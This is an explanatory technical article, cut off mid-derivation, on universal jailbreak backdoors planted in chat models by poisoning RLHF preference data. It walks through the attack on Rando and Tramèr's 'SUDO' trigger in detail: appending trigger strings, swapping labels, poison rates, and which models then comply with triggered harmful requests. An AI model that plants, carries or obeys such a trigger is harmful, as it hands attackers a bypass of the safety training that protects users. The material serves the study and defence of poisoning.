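# Universal jailbreak backdoors planted through poisoned human feedback

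## How human feedback trains a model, and what an annotator controls

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People read two answers to the same prompt and pick one. A second model learns to predict their picks, and the language model then trains to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Developers use RLHF to make chatbots more helpful and to make them refuse requests for help with crime, violence or abuse.

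This training relies on the people who compare the model's answers. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied what a dishonest annotator could do. Their attacker writes harmful prompts, ends each one with a secret trigger string such as "SUDO", and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. If the attack works, the finished model refuses harmful requests as usual but complies when the prompt contains the trigger. Rando and Tramèr called this a universal jailbreak backdoor.

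RLHF is now one of several methods developers use to train a model after its initial training on text. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) groups it under "post-training" with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Developers have also replaced some human judgements with judgements from other models. Where they still pay people to compare answers, annotators can influence training through the steps below.

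### The four stages

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. After its initial training, a model only continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. SFT trains it to reproduce example answers to given prompts until it can hold a conversation, though its answers are still unreliable. The resulting model is usually written $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$, where $\pi$ stands for "policy", meaning the language model viewed as a rule for choosing answers.

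Developers then collect preference pairs. The model produces two answers to one prompt, a person picks between them by some criterion such as harmlessness, and the dataset stores the prompt $p$ with one answer marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". As Lambert points out, the chosen answer is often not correct, since the person only has to prefer it to the other answer.

In the third stage the pairs train a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and gives a single number, $r_\phi(p, x)$. Developers usually build it from a language model by adding a small layer that outputs the score. For each pair, training reduces the log-sigmoid loss:

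$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(p, x^{\text{chosen}}) - r_\phi(p, x^{\text{rejected}})\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the gap between the two scores into a probability that a person would prefer the chosen answer. When the scores are equal, that probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer leads by two points, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it trails by two points, the loss is 2.13. Training therefore pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down, most strongly when the model ranks the answers in the wrong order. The loss contains no term for the content of the answers, so an attacker can reverse the push just by swapping the two labels. In a flipped pair, the prompt contains the trigger and the attacker has swapped the labels. Such pairs train the reward model to score the harmful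 answer higher when the trigger is present.

Policy optimization is the last stage. The policy writes its own answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper in which OpenAI described its InstructGPT models, gives the quantity to maximize in essentially this form:

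$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_{\text{RL}}(p)}\big[r_\phi(p, x)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{RL}}(p)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}(p)\big) \;+\; \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{text}}\big[\log \pi_{\text{RL}}(x)\big]$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's own answers. The second is the KL penalty, in which $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the SFT model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The third term rewards the policy for still predicting ordinary text well, so that it keeps its other abilities as training raises its score. The appendix to the ETH Zurich paper has the reward model in this term where the policy should be, apparently by mistake. *Safe RLHF* (2023), whose code Rando and Tramèr built on, uses a public set of instructions and answers for the third term because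 the text from the model's initial training is not available.

Without the penalty, the policy could drift into strange answers that the reward model has never seen and happens to overrate. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write out the policy that would be best if only the first two terms counted:

$$\pi^*(x \mid p) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{SFT}}(x \mid p)\, \exp\!\big(r_\phi(p, x)/\beta\big)$$

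The optimal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows with its score. A one-point advantage over another answer multiplies the odds between them by about 7.4 at $\beta = 0.5$ and by about 1.6 at $\beta = 2$. An answer that the SFT model almost never gives therefore needs a large advantage to become common. PPO also has to find this optimum by trial, because it can only reinforce answers that the policy produces. In practice the penalty can be very weak. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) set its weight to 0.001 and suspected that it was unnecessary.

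Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the preference pairs without a separate reward model or newly sampled answers. It makes each chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, usually with the SFT model as the reference point.

### Jailbreaks and backdoors

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. People find jailbreaks after training, by hand or with an automated search, without changing the model. A backdoor is a behaviour planted during training by altering part of the data so that the model associates a trigger with an outcome. The attacker chooses the trigger and so doesn't have to search for one. The trigger "SUDO" works only on a model that has been trained to associate it with an outcome. When Rando and Tramèr added it to prompts for an unpoisoned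 model, they saw no effect.

Most earlier backdoors in language models were targeted, meaning that the trigger produced one particular behaviour. For example, Alexander Wan and colleagues needed only around 100 poisoned examples in supervised fine-tuning to make a model speak badly of a chosen person or thing. Targeted backdoors can also be planted through RLHF. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) describes one called RankPoison, whose trigger makes a model's answers much longer. A universal jailbreak backdoor must instead make the model comply with any harmful prompt that contains the trigger, even on subjects absent from the poisoned data. The trigger works like `sudo`, the Unix command that lets a user act with an administrator's powers.

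"Universal" here refers to the range of requests the backdoor works on. The trigger can still be one fixed string, as in the ETH Zurich work. *GREAT* (2025) describes RLHF backdoors that respond to a whole distribution of triggers, including some that were absent from training. An attacker also doesn't need human feedback. *Backdoors in RLVR* reports planting jailbreak backdoors through reinforcement learning without a reward model.

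### What the annotator controls

Rando and Tramèr define their attacker narrowly, as one of the annotators in the second stage. The attacker contributes some number of prompts, on any subject and in any wording. For each prompt, a model that has not yet had safety training produces two answers, and the attacker labels one as more harmless. The attacker aims to plant the backdoor while keeping the model's behaviour safe whenever the trigger is absent, so that ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor.

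This leaves a good deal out of reach. The annotator does not write the answers. If the model offers two refusals, or two pieces of nonsense, there is no harmful answer to promote. In the reinforcement learning stage the annotator labels nothing: the policy writes the answers, the reward model scores them, and the attacker's influence survives only through what the reward model has learned and through the prompts. For these reasons the two researchers expected RLHF to be harder to poison than supervised fine-tuning, where an attacker may supply the very text that the model learns to reproduce. (In their own experiments the altered pairs also went into the SFT stage. They did this for simplicity, and report that the attack works with clean SFT data as well.)

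The prompts matter because Rando and Tramèr assume that the developer reuses the reward model's training prompts in the PPO stage, an assumption they call crucial. Without it, even if the reward model learned the trigger perfectly, the policy would never encounter the trigger in training, so it would never be rewarded for behaving differently when the trigger appears.

The 2023 study assumes that the developer reuses the prompts from the comparison data to train the policy. The assumption comes from Bai and colleagues, whose pipeline fitted it only in part, because they added 369,000 model-written prompts to the 137,000 from the comparisons. An attacker who supplied 5% of the comparison prompts would have supplied roughly 1.4% of that mixture. OpenAI's procedure for InstructGPT hardly fitted the assumption and was less favourable still to an attacker among the annotators. According to *Training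 language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired labelers wrote some of the prompts for the reward model, but all 31,000 prompts in the PPO stage came from customers. An annotator who wanted the trigger in that stage would have had to submit it as a customer, and OpenAI kept at most 200 prompts per user. The poison rates in the 2023 study therefore hold for a developer who reuses every prompt and adds none.

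### The data most of the experiments share

Rando and Tramèr simulated the attacker by editing a public dataset instead of hiring annotators, because collecting new comparisons was too expensive. They picked some of the pairs, added the trigger to the end of each prompt and swapped the labels. The dataset was "harmless-base", part of the feedback that Bai and colleagues collected at the AI company Anthropic and published in 2022. *CLHA* (2024) gives its size as 42,537 training pairs and 2,312 test pairs. The poison rate is the share of the data that the attacker has altered, so a rate of 0.5% on harmless-base is 212 training pairs and 5% is about 2,100.

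A "prompt" in this dataset can be a long conversation that ends with the person's latest message. Anthropic's workers chatted with a 52-billion-parameter model and compared two answers at every turn, making about four comparisons per conversation. In every experiment that reuses this data, the answers therefore come from Anthropic's 2022 model rather than the model under attack. An attacker in a live project could adapt the prompts to what the model tends to say, so they might do better or worse than the simulations suggest.

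The attacker's prompts would not look out of place, because Anthropic asked its workers to provoke the model into harmful answers. A model needs examples of harmful requests to learn to refuse them. A worker who submits hundreds of prompts about theft or violence is doing the job as described, and a search of the data for harmful prompts would flag nearly every worker.

Harmful answers marked "chosen" are also common in the honest data. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read a random tenth of the chosen answers in the harmless part of the dataset, about 4,200 of them, and sorted them by hand. Only 11.8% were refusals or explanations of why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed, for instance by repeating the question or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were plainly harmful and had been chosen only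 because the other answer was worse.

Honest labeling mistakes also make poisoned labels harder to detect. Rando and Tramèr describe annotators as picking the more harmless answer, but Anthropic's interface asked for the more harmful one, and the published labels reverse that choice. (An attacker there would have clicked on the opposite answer.) Bai and colleagues had asked for the more harmless answer in an early version, but workers who were trying to provoke harmful answers sometimes got confused when they had to choose harmless ones. They did not filter workers by label quality, and their researchers agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, so a wrong label in such data is weak evidence of sabotage. The only unusual feature is the trigger, the same string at the end of many prompts. A developer who counted repeated endings might well notice it, but Rando and Tramèr assume that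 nobody checks.

### Three measures of success

Experiments on these backdoors report their results in three ways.

Reward model accuracy, a third-stage measure, is the share of test pairs in which the reward model scores the answer chosen in the original human labels above the rejected one. An unpoisoned model reaches about 75% on harmless-base, which is good for such noisy data. To test an attack, researchers add the trigger to every test prompt and measure accuracy again. A result near 50% means that the reward model does no better than chance when the trigger is present, and one well below 50% means that the trigger has largely reversed its preferences.

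The clean reward score measures how harmful the finished policy's answers are, with lower scores for more harmful answers. The policy answers a set of harmful prompts with and without the trigger, and a separate reward model trained on unpoisoned data scores the answers. Rando and Tramèr used 224 test prompts and removed the trigger before scoring, so that any difference in score had to come from the answers.

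Attack success rate (ASR) is how often the model complies with harmful prompts that contain the trigger. A person or another model has to judge whether the model complied or refused in each answer.

Results on one measure can't be converted into results on another. An accuracy of 40% with the trigger present means that the reward model scores the more harmful answer higher in 60% of pairs, while an attack success rate (ASR) of 40% means that a chat model complied with 40% of requests. Accuracy doesn't measure what the policy will write, since the policy may never have learned to exploit the reward model's error. The clean reward score and ASR both measure the policy's answers, but the score is an average, while ASR counts the answers that comply. The same drop in average score could come from a few extremely bad answers or many mildly bad ones, and the ASR would differ greatly.

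The clean reward score also has no fixed zero. The loss depends only on differences between scores, and Rafailov and colleagues show that adding the same amount to every score for a prompt doesn't change which answers the reward model prefers or which policy is best. Answers that score −2 under one study's reward model may not be as harmful as answers that score −2 under another's. Attack success rate (ASR) has a fixed scale from 0 to 100%, but it depends on the choice of prompts and the strictness of the judge. It also means little without the rate at which the same model complies when the trigger is absent.

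## The first experiment: poisoning the reward model

The attack has to change the reward model before it can change the chat model, so Rando and Tramèr first tested the reward model on its own. After they swapped the labels on 212 of about 42,500 preference pairs, the reward model scored the wrong answer higher than the right one more often than not when the trigger was present. They released their results in November 2023 and presented them in 2024 at ICLR, a machine learning conference.

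### How they made the flipped pairs

The researchers made their flipped pairs from a random subset of harmless-base, with "SUDO" as the trigger, and left every other pair alone. They did this at six poison rates from 0.5% to 10%, and trained a separate reward model on each altered dataset. The reward models had either 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and started from Meta's LLaMA-2 models. The researchers had used conversations about both helpfulness and harmlessness for the earlier supervised fine-tuning, but they trained the reward models only on the harmlessness pairs.

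Two inequalities define success. Let $x^{+}$ be the answer that the original worker preferred, $x^{-}$ the other answer and $t$ the trigger. The attacker wants

$$r_\phi(p, x^{+}) > r_\phi(p, x^{-})$$

$$r_\phi(p + t, x^{+}) < r_\phi(p + t, x^{-})$$

The reward model should score the answer the human chose above the other answer when the prompt is plain, and below it when the prompt ends in the trigger. The answers are the same in both lines.

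Because the subset was random, nobody read the pairs before swapping them. A swap reverses the original worker's choice, but in some pairs neither answer was harmful. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reused the procedure on newer models and printed two of the flipped pairs. One prompt asks why some people refuse a COVID-19 vaccine, and the swap promotes an answer that calls the vaccines proven safe. The other asks for help attacking a politician, and neither answer provides it. According to the caption, such data teaches the reward model to prefer compliance with harmful requests, but neither example contains a compliant answer.

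In a real attack, an annotator would read both answers and mark the more harmful one. Those labels would favour the more harmful answer more consistently than random swaps do, so the attack might need fewer pairs than the simulation. The simulated data trains the reward model to do something closer to "when the trigger is present, reverse the usual preference".

### Accuracy with and without the trigger

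Rando and Tramèr measured each reward model's accuracy on about 2,200 held-out pairs, with and without the trigger. The table shows the results as percentages. The paper gives the number of flipped pairs for only the lowest and highest rates; the other counts follow from the dataset's size.

| Poison rate (harmless-base) | Flipped pairs | 7B, no trigger | 7B, trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, trigger |
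|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 73.1 | 73.3 | 76.6 | 76.3 |
| 0.5% | 212 | 74.5 | 42.5 | 75.0 | 45.1 |
| 1% | about 425 | 74.6 | 42.3 | 75.8 | 42.0 |
| 3% | about 1,276 | 74.1 | 38.2 | 76.4 | 29.5 |
| 4% | about 1,701 | 74.0 | 30.4 | 76.0 | 31.4 |
| 5% | about 2,127 | 74.4 | 28.2 | 77.0 | 28.7 |
| 10% | 4,253 | 74.1 | 27.2 | 75.2 | 28.4 |

(The paper's text at one point prints the lowest rate as 0.05%. That is a slip, since 212 pairs are 0.5% of the dataset and the tables use 0.5%.)

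Without the trigger, poisoning made no visible difference. Every poisoned 7B model scored slightly above the unpoisoned one. The poisoned 13B models scored a point or two above or below their unpoisoned counterpart, which is about what chance would produce on a test set of this size. A developer who checked the reward model only against honest labels would have no reason to suspect poisoning.

A later test supports the same conclusion. Rando and Tramèr's group at ETH Zurich, SPY Lab, released the 7B reward model with 10% poisoning, and its model card lists "SUDO" as the trigger. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, compared this model with three unpoisoned ones on the harmless-base test pairs. The poisoned model scored 73.9% and the others between 53.0% and 63.8%, so someone choosing a reward model by its accuracy on this test would have picked the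 poisoned one. But it had an advantage because it was trained on the same dataset, and two of the unpoisoned models did far better on a broader benchmark.

Greater model size gave no consistent protection either. The 13B model was slightly more robust at 0.5% and much less robust at 3%. Rando and Tramèr note that two sizes are too few to draw a conclusion and that larger models need testing.

### Why more poison soon stops helping

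The first 212 poisoned pairs cause most of the drop in accuracy. Raising the poisoning rate from 5% to 10% lowers the 7B model's accuracy by only one more point, and the 13B model's by even less, because the attack has almost nothing left to reverse.

Suppose a reward model ranks 73% of pairs correctly and the trigger reverses every ranking. Its accuracy with the trigger is then 27%, because only the pairs it originally got wrong are now right. To lower accuracy further, the trigger would have to reverse the correct rankings and leave the incorrect ones unchanged. Training on the flipped pairs does little to teach the model this, because they contain the same disagreements and labeling errors as the honest pairs, but reversed.

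The 7B model with 5% poisoning was 74.4% accurate without the trigger, so reversing every ranking would lower its accuracy to 25.6%. With the trigger, its accuracy was 28.2%. If the trigger reverses right and wrong rankings equally often, it reverses about 95% of them. By the same calculation, the trigger reverses about 65% of rankings with 0.5% poisoning and about 97% with 10% poisoning. In the 13B model with 10% poisoning, it reverses slightly fewer, roughly 93%.

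Liu and colleagues checked the reversal pair by pair on the released 7B model. Adding "SUDO" flipped 1,580 pairs, or 92.5% of those the model had ranked correctly. Both inequalities therefore hold for 68% of the whole test set, out of a possible 73.9%, the share the model ranked correctly without the trigger. Together with the 27.2% accuracy that Rando and Tramèr report with the trigger, this suggests that the trigger also corrected roughly 83% of the model's mistakes. Those corrections would not help an attacker who wanted only harmful answers to score well, but a general reversal would produce them.

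The reversal also reached questions unrelated to harm, even though Rando and Tramèr had poisoned only conversations from the harmlessness data. TruthfulQA is a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods from people and models. Liu and colleagues paired its reference answers with wrong answers written by language models, and the poisoned reward model scored the reference answer higher in 63.6% of pairs. Adding "SUDO" to the prompt reversed 96.9% of those correct rankings.

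### Why a few hundred pairs are enough

A small, simplified example shows how 212 poisoned pairs can outweigh more than 42,000 clean ones. The example is invented and does not come from Rando and Tramèr's paper.

For a single kind of pair, with one harmless and one harmful answer, let $m$ be the harmless answer's lead in score without the trigger and $m + s$ its lead with the trigger. The trigger's whole effect on the lead is then $s$. This effect has to come from the trigger and the answers together, because a trigger that raised or lowered both scores equally would leave the lead unchanged.

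Suppose honest workers choose the harmless answer 73% of the time. Under the log-sigmoid loss, the average loss on an honest pair is

$$-0.73 \log \sigma(m) - 0.27 \log \sigma(-m)$$

which is lowest when $\sigma(m) = 0.73$, or $m \approx 1$. The attacker swaps the labels on the flipped pairs, so these mark the harmless answer as chosen only 27% of the time. Their average loss is

$$-0.27 \log \sigma(m+s) - 0.73 \log \sigma(-(m+s))$$

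which is lowest when $m + s \approx -1$. The best value of $s$ is therefore about $-2$, enough to turn a lead of one point into a deficit of one point.

With $N$ honest pairs and $n$ flipped ones, the slope of the total loss with respect to $s$ is

$$n\,\big(\sigma(m+s) - 0.27\big)$$

The best value of $s$ does not depend on $N$. No honest prompt contains the trigger, so $s$ does not affect the loss on any honest pair, and adding another million honest pairs would leave the best value at $-2$. It would also be $-2$ with either 212 or 4,253 flipped pairs.

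The trigger makes this possible. If the attacker swapped the same 212 labels without adding it, the same $m$ would have to fit both the swapped pairs and the honest ones. The share of labels favouring the harmless answer would fall from 73% to 72.8%, and the best $m$ would move from 0.99 to 0.98. An attacker who can only change labels always faces this conflict with the honest labels. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) studies in theory how few label flips such an attacker needs to steer a reward model to a chosen target.

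Flipping 212 pairs works less well than flipping 4,253, even though the best $s$ in the example doesn't depend on $n$. The example leaves out two reasons for this. Training stops after a limited number of updates, and only the flipped pairs move $s$, so it moves less when there are fewer of them. A real reward model also has no single number to adjust. It has to learn from the flipped pairs how to reverse its ranking on any subject, and 212 pairs seem to teach it only part of the rule.

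The honest pairs matter indirectly, because one network produces both $m$ and $s$. A change that reversed the ranking everywhere would damage $m$, and training on the honest pairs would counteract it. The accuracy table suggests that the two effects separate well in practice, and Liu and colleagues found more direct evidence inside the released model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's internal activity as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. Of the 16,384 features, they suppressed the 200 whose activity increased most when "SUDO" was present.

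The reward model then correctly ranked 95.1% of the pairs that the trigger had flipped, and it kept 95.6% of its correct rankings on pairs without the trigger. The correction therefore removed most of $s$ and kept most of $m$. A cruder correction, subtracting the average change in the model's raw activity, recovered only 0.8% of the flipped pairs. Both methods need examples containing the trigger, so they can only repair a backdoor that is already known.

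The missing $N$ also raises the question of whether the count of poisoned pairs matters more than their share. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the count mattered more when they poisoned the initial training of models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number of poisoned documents an attacker needed stayed nearly constant as the training text grew from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (the units of text a model reads). The same held in fine-tuning. These results fit the example, though the experiments did not involve the reward models described here. Rando and Tramèr used only one dataset size, so their results cannot separate the effect of a 0.5% poisoning rate from the effect of 212 poisoned pairs.

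### Choosing the pairs

Rando and Tramèr also tried two ways of choosing which pairs to poison. An "oracle" attacker used an unpoisoned reward model to find the conversations where the harmless answer led the harmful one by the widest margin, and poisoned those. A "narrow" attacker poisoned only conversations about one harmful topic, murder. The test set was unchanged and covered every subject. These are the 7B accuracies with the trigger present, in per cent:

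| Poison rate (harmless-base) | Random pairs | Widest margins | Murder only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 42.5 | 49.1 | 54.4 |
| 1% | 42.3 | 43.7 | 36.3 |
| 3% | 38.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |
| 4% | 30.4 | 29.1 | 28.2 |
| 5% | 28.2 | 28.1 | 29.2 |
| 10% | 27.2 | 26.9 | – |

The researchers describe all three strategies as comparable, which is fair from 4% upwards, where each comes close to full inversion. Below that, the gaps are wide. With 212 pairs, both selective attackers did worse than the random one, and the narrow attacker failed to push accuracy below 50%. At 3%, both did better than the random attacker by eight or nine points. The test set is large enough that the choice of test pairs would rarely produce such gaps by chance. But the table gives one result per setting, and two training runs on different random subsets might differ by several points. A possible sign of this variation is that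 doubling the random attacker's poison from 0.5% to 1% changed almost nothing. Finding the best strategy at low rates would take repeated runs.

The loss function does give a reason not to expect much from the oracle's method. At the start of training, before the trigger has any effect, a flipped pair that marks the harmful answer as chosen pushes on $s$ with a strength of $\sigma(m)$. For a pair with a wide margin of three points, that is 0.95. For a pair with no margin at all, it is still 0.5. Picking the widest margins can therefore at most double the initial push per pair. (In direct preference optimization, later researchers found that selection matters a good deal more.)

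The results from poisoning a single topic are more striking. At a 1% poisoning rate, about 425 poisoned conversations about murder were enough to reverse most of the reward model's rankings on a test set that also covers theft, drugs, racism and many other subjects. The reward model evidently doesn't need examples from each subject to respond to the trigger there, although the chat model generalized less readily from one topic.

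### Choosing the trigger

To test whether the choice of "SUDO" mattered, the researchers poisoned 7B reward models with six other triggers: a single dollar sign (one token), a run of five question marks, two nonsense strings, such as `chuela2502`, and two made-up words, `BeHarmfulNow` and `SuperGodModeActivated`. Accuracy followed similar curves for all six, with and without the trigger, so the string's meaning and length seem to matter little.

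The question marks are the hardest case for the argument that honest data does not affect $s$, because many honest prompts end in a question mark and a few may end in several. The attack still worked, so the trigger need not be an exotic string, though it presumably has to be rare enough at the end of a prompt that honest pairs seldom contain it. Sanderson and colleagues even used an ordinary sentence in which the user asks for an honest answer. The varied triggers in *GREAT* rely on the same method of appending and swapping.

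### Confidence in the wrong answer

Accuracy counts a ranking as wrong whether the harmful answer leads by a hundredth of a point or by five points. Rando and Tramèr therefore also plotted each test pair's margin, the human-preferred answer's lead in score, with the trigger against its margin without it. (Their formula for the margin with the trigger prints "chosen" twice, which would make it zero for every pair. The second should be "rejected".)

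In the unpoisoned models, the two margins rose together because "SUDO" made no difference. As the poison rate increased, the relationship became negative and then strengthened. The reward model made its most confident errors on the pairs it had ranked correctly with the most confidence. The researchers rescaled the margins before plotting them, so the plots show this pattern but not how many points the harmful answers led by.

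This corrects a simplification in the worked example. If $s$ were the same for every pair, the trigger would lower all the margins equally, and the pairs with the largest margins would still have the largest margins. A negative relationship requires a larger shift for pairs with a larger $m$. The example's solution meets this requirement because the best $s$ is about $-2m$, so a pair with a lead of three points would need a shift of six.

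A larger margin in favor of the wrong answer helps the attacker in the next stage, because PPO trains the policy on the answers' scores and not just their ranking.

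## The second experiment: carrying the backdoor into the chat model

Rando and Tramèr next trained chat models against the poisoned reward models, and found this step much harder to attack. With 4% of harmless-base poisoned, the trigger reversed about nine in ten of the reward model's rankings, but the chat model still refused harmful requests. It complied only when they poisoned 5% of the data, about 2,127 pairs, which is ten times the 212 pairs that pushed the reward model's accuracy below 50%.

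### How they trained and tested the chat models

The policies were LLaMA-2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The researchers used 7B reward models for both sizes to save compute. PPO made one pass (epoch) through the training prompts. Because the researchers reused the attacker's prompts along with everyone else's, the share of PPO prompts that ended in "SUDO" equaled the poison rate.

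The policies answered the 224 test prompts with and without the trigger. They used greedy decoding, which picks the most likely next token at every step and so gives one fixed answer per prompt. The clean reward model that scored the answers had 7 billion parameters.

Greedy decoding limits what this test can detect. A policy that would comply in 30% of random samples would often look safe, because greedy decoding tends to reproduce the more common behaviour, which here is refusal. A backdoor could therefore strengthen without lowering the scores much, then lower them sharply once compliance became more likely than refusal. This may account for some of the abrupt changes in the results below.

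As a baseline, the researchers also trained policies against a clean reward model. PPO raised these policies' scores well above those of models with only supervised fine-tuning, which confirmed that the training worked.

### The backdoor appears at 5%

At both model sizes, the scores with and without the trigger separated at a 5% poison rate and moved further apart at 10%. Without the trigger, the average score stayed about as high as in the unpoisoned policies. Rando and Tramèr concluded that model size does not affect robustness. Nothing in their results contradicts this, but two sizes trained against the same 7B reward models are weak evidence for it.

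They reported these results as distributions of clean reward scores and did not count how often each policy complied. They also printed answers to eight test prompts about topics such as theft, violence and framing someone for a crime, and these answers are the best guide to what the scores meant.

With the trigger present, the policies trained at 1% and 4% poisoning responded to each of the eight requests with a refusal or a claim not to have understood. At 5%, the 13B policy complied with all eight, usually in a single sentence. The 7B policy wrote longer, often rambling answers. It refused one request outright and answered another with a long list that repeated itself until it reached the length limit.

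At 10% the answers became shorter and blunter. The 7B policy responded to each prompt with one line, typically urging the person to go ahead. The 13B policy gave six of the eight a bare agreement of one or two words and no instructions at all. The clean reward model scores such answers as more harmful, but someone who wanted practical help would get little from them. Lower scores at 10% therefore show a stronger backdoor without showing a more useful one. (The researchers themselves caution that 7B models can offer only limited information on these subjects.)

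The answers to prompts without the trigger were safe, but many were also useless. At 10% poisoning, the 7B policy answered all eight of these prompts with three dots, and the 13B policy did the same for seven. Even the unpoisoned 7B policy answered six of the eight with "Sorry, what?". A clean reward model can rate such answers as harmless, since nearly half of the preferred answers that Chehbouni and colleagues read in this dataset were harmless only because the model had failed.

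A check based on average harmlessness scores would therefore have missed the backdoor. But a developer who read a few answers from the 10% policies would have seen that something was wrong, even without suspecting a trigger.

### Three changes at 3%

To see what the threshold depended on, the researchers kept the poison rate at 3%, where the ordinary attack fails, and changed one part of the procedure at a time. The table compares these 7B runs with the ordinary ones. The counts of triggered prompts follow from the dataset size and the number of epochs.

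| Poison rate (harmless-base) | Variation | Triggered prompts seen in PPO | Backdoor in the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | none | about 1,276 | no |
| 3% | two PPO epochs | about 2,552 | yes, but weaker than at 5% |
| 3% | murder prompts only | about 1,276 | yes on murder, little elsewhere |
| 4% | none | about 1,701 | no |
| 5% | none | about 2,127 | yes |
| 10% | none | about 4,253 | yes, stronger |

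The fourth run at 3% added helpfulness data, so it has no comparable count. Rando and Tramèr had suspected that training only for harmlessness might teach the policy to avoid answering anything, leaving few harmful answers for the trigger to bring out. They trained a reward model on both kinds of conversation and ran PPO on both, but the backdoor did not generalize any better. This shows that helpfulness data can't make a failing attack succeed at 3%, but not whether it would help or hinder an attack that already works at 5%.

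In the two-epoch run at 3%, the policy was trained on about 2,552 triggered prompts, more than the 2,127 in the ordinary run at 5%, but the backdoor was still weaker. The researchers took this as a sign that the poison rate matters more than the number of triggered prompts used to train the policy. That may be right, but the reward models also differed. The one trained at 3% was less thoroughly poisoned, with an accuracy of 38.2% when the trigger was present, against 28.2% for the one trained at 5%. Separating the two causes would require training policies on different numbers of triggered prompts against one fixed reward model.

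In the single-topic attack, all the flipped pairs came from conversations about murder. In one version, the researchers also picked the most harmful of these, as ranked by a clean reward model. The finished policy often complied with triggered prompts about murder, but much less often with those about other harmful subjects. This attack takes less effort, but the backdoor is no longer fully universal.

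The failure to generalize seems to have happened in the PPO stage. The murder-only reward model at 3% had reversed its rankings on every kind of harmful subject about as thoroughly as the ordinary one at 4%, so it would probably also have rewarded a harmful answer to a triggered question about theft. But every triggered prompt in the policy's training was about murder. The policy could be rewarded for compliance only on that subject, and the behavior carried over little to others. It did have 1,276 triggered prompts about murder to learn from, far more than it would have had on any one subject if an attacker had spread the same number over all of them.

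### Why an inverted reward model is not enough

A reward model trains directly on the attacker's labels, with both answers supplied, whereas PPO trains a policy on answers it generates itself. If the policy refuses a triggered prompt, the poisoned reward model gives the refusal a low score, but it has no harmful answer to score highly. PPO compares each answer's score with an estimate of the policy's usual score. If the policy always refused, that estimate would soon fall to match the low scores, and training would do little to change its behavior. The policy must sometimes write harmful answers before training can make them more common.

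Suppose the policy writes one answer per prompt and has a fixed 1% chance of answering a triggered prompt harmfully. In one epoch, it would write about 13 harmful answers to triggered prompts at a 3% poison rate and about 21 at 5%. If the chance were 20%, it would write about 255 and 425. Real training raises the chance over time, so early harmful answers lead to more. Rando and Tramèr give a similar reason for the effect of the poison rate: more triggered prompts create more opportunities for the policy to be rewarded for harmful behaviour.

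The reward model also rewards harmless answers to about 40,000 prompts without the trigger. Such unpoisoned examples hardly affected the trigger's influence in the reward model, but they probably do affect it in the policy, at least early on. Until the policy learns to treat triggered prompts differently, it will increasingly refuse those too, so harmful answers after the trigger may become rarer before they become more common.

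A different kind of attack supports the idea that the starting chance matters. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) poisoned preference data so that an 11-billion-parameter model would praise or criticize a chosen company or group, such as Coca-Cola or refugees. They used no trigger, and they replaced PPO with Best-of-N training, in which the model writes 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the best one, and the model then trains to reproduce it. They ran three rounds for each of 24 combinations of dataset, target and sentiment, and the attack succeeded in 18.

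The attack succeeded whenever the model mentioned the target in the desired way in more than 5.3% of its samples before the first round. Baumgärtner and colleagues inferred that an attacker who could poison only the reward model would probably need a clean model that already did this at about that rate. This is plausible because in Best-of-N the reward model, however heavily poisoned, can select the desired answer only if at least one sample contains it. With 32 independent samples, the chance of that is about 82% at a rate of 5.3%, 28% at 1%, and 3% at 0.1%.

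The 5.3% figure does not apply to PPO, which uses its samples differently. It also came from models trained on poisoned text in the supervised stage, so the researchers extrapolated when they applied it to a clean starting model. But the same dependence should hold for any method that learns from the policy's own answers.

### How the KL penalty sets the target

The KL penalty adds a further obstacle. As Rafailov and colleagues describe, developers usually subtract it from the score of each answer, so that PPO actually maximizes

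$$r_\phi(p, x) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}(x \mid p)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(x \mid p)}$$

The KL penalty on an answer grows as the answer becomes more likely than it was in the SFT model. If harmful answers to a triggered prompt rise from 1% to 50%, each incurs a penalty of $\beta \log 50$, or about $3.9\beta$. Refusals fall from 99% to 50%, so each gains a bonus of about $0.7\beta$. The poisoned reward model must therefore score harmful answers at least $4.6\beta$ above refusals to hold the policy at an even split.

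The general rule comes from the same balance. Let $h_0$ be the starting chance of a harmful answer, $h$ the chance after training, and $\Delta$ the lead in reward that the poisoned model gives to harmful answers. Training has nothing more to gain when harmful answers and refusals have equal scores after the penalty:

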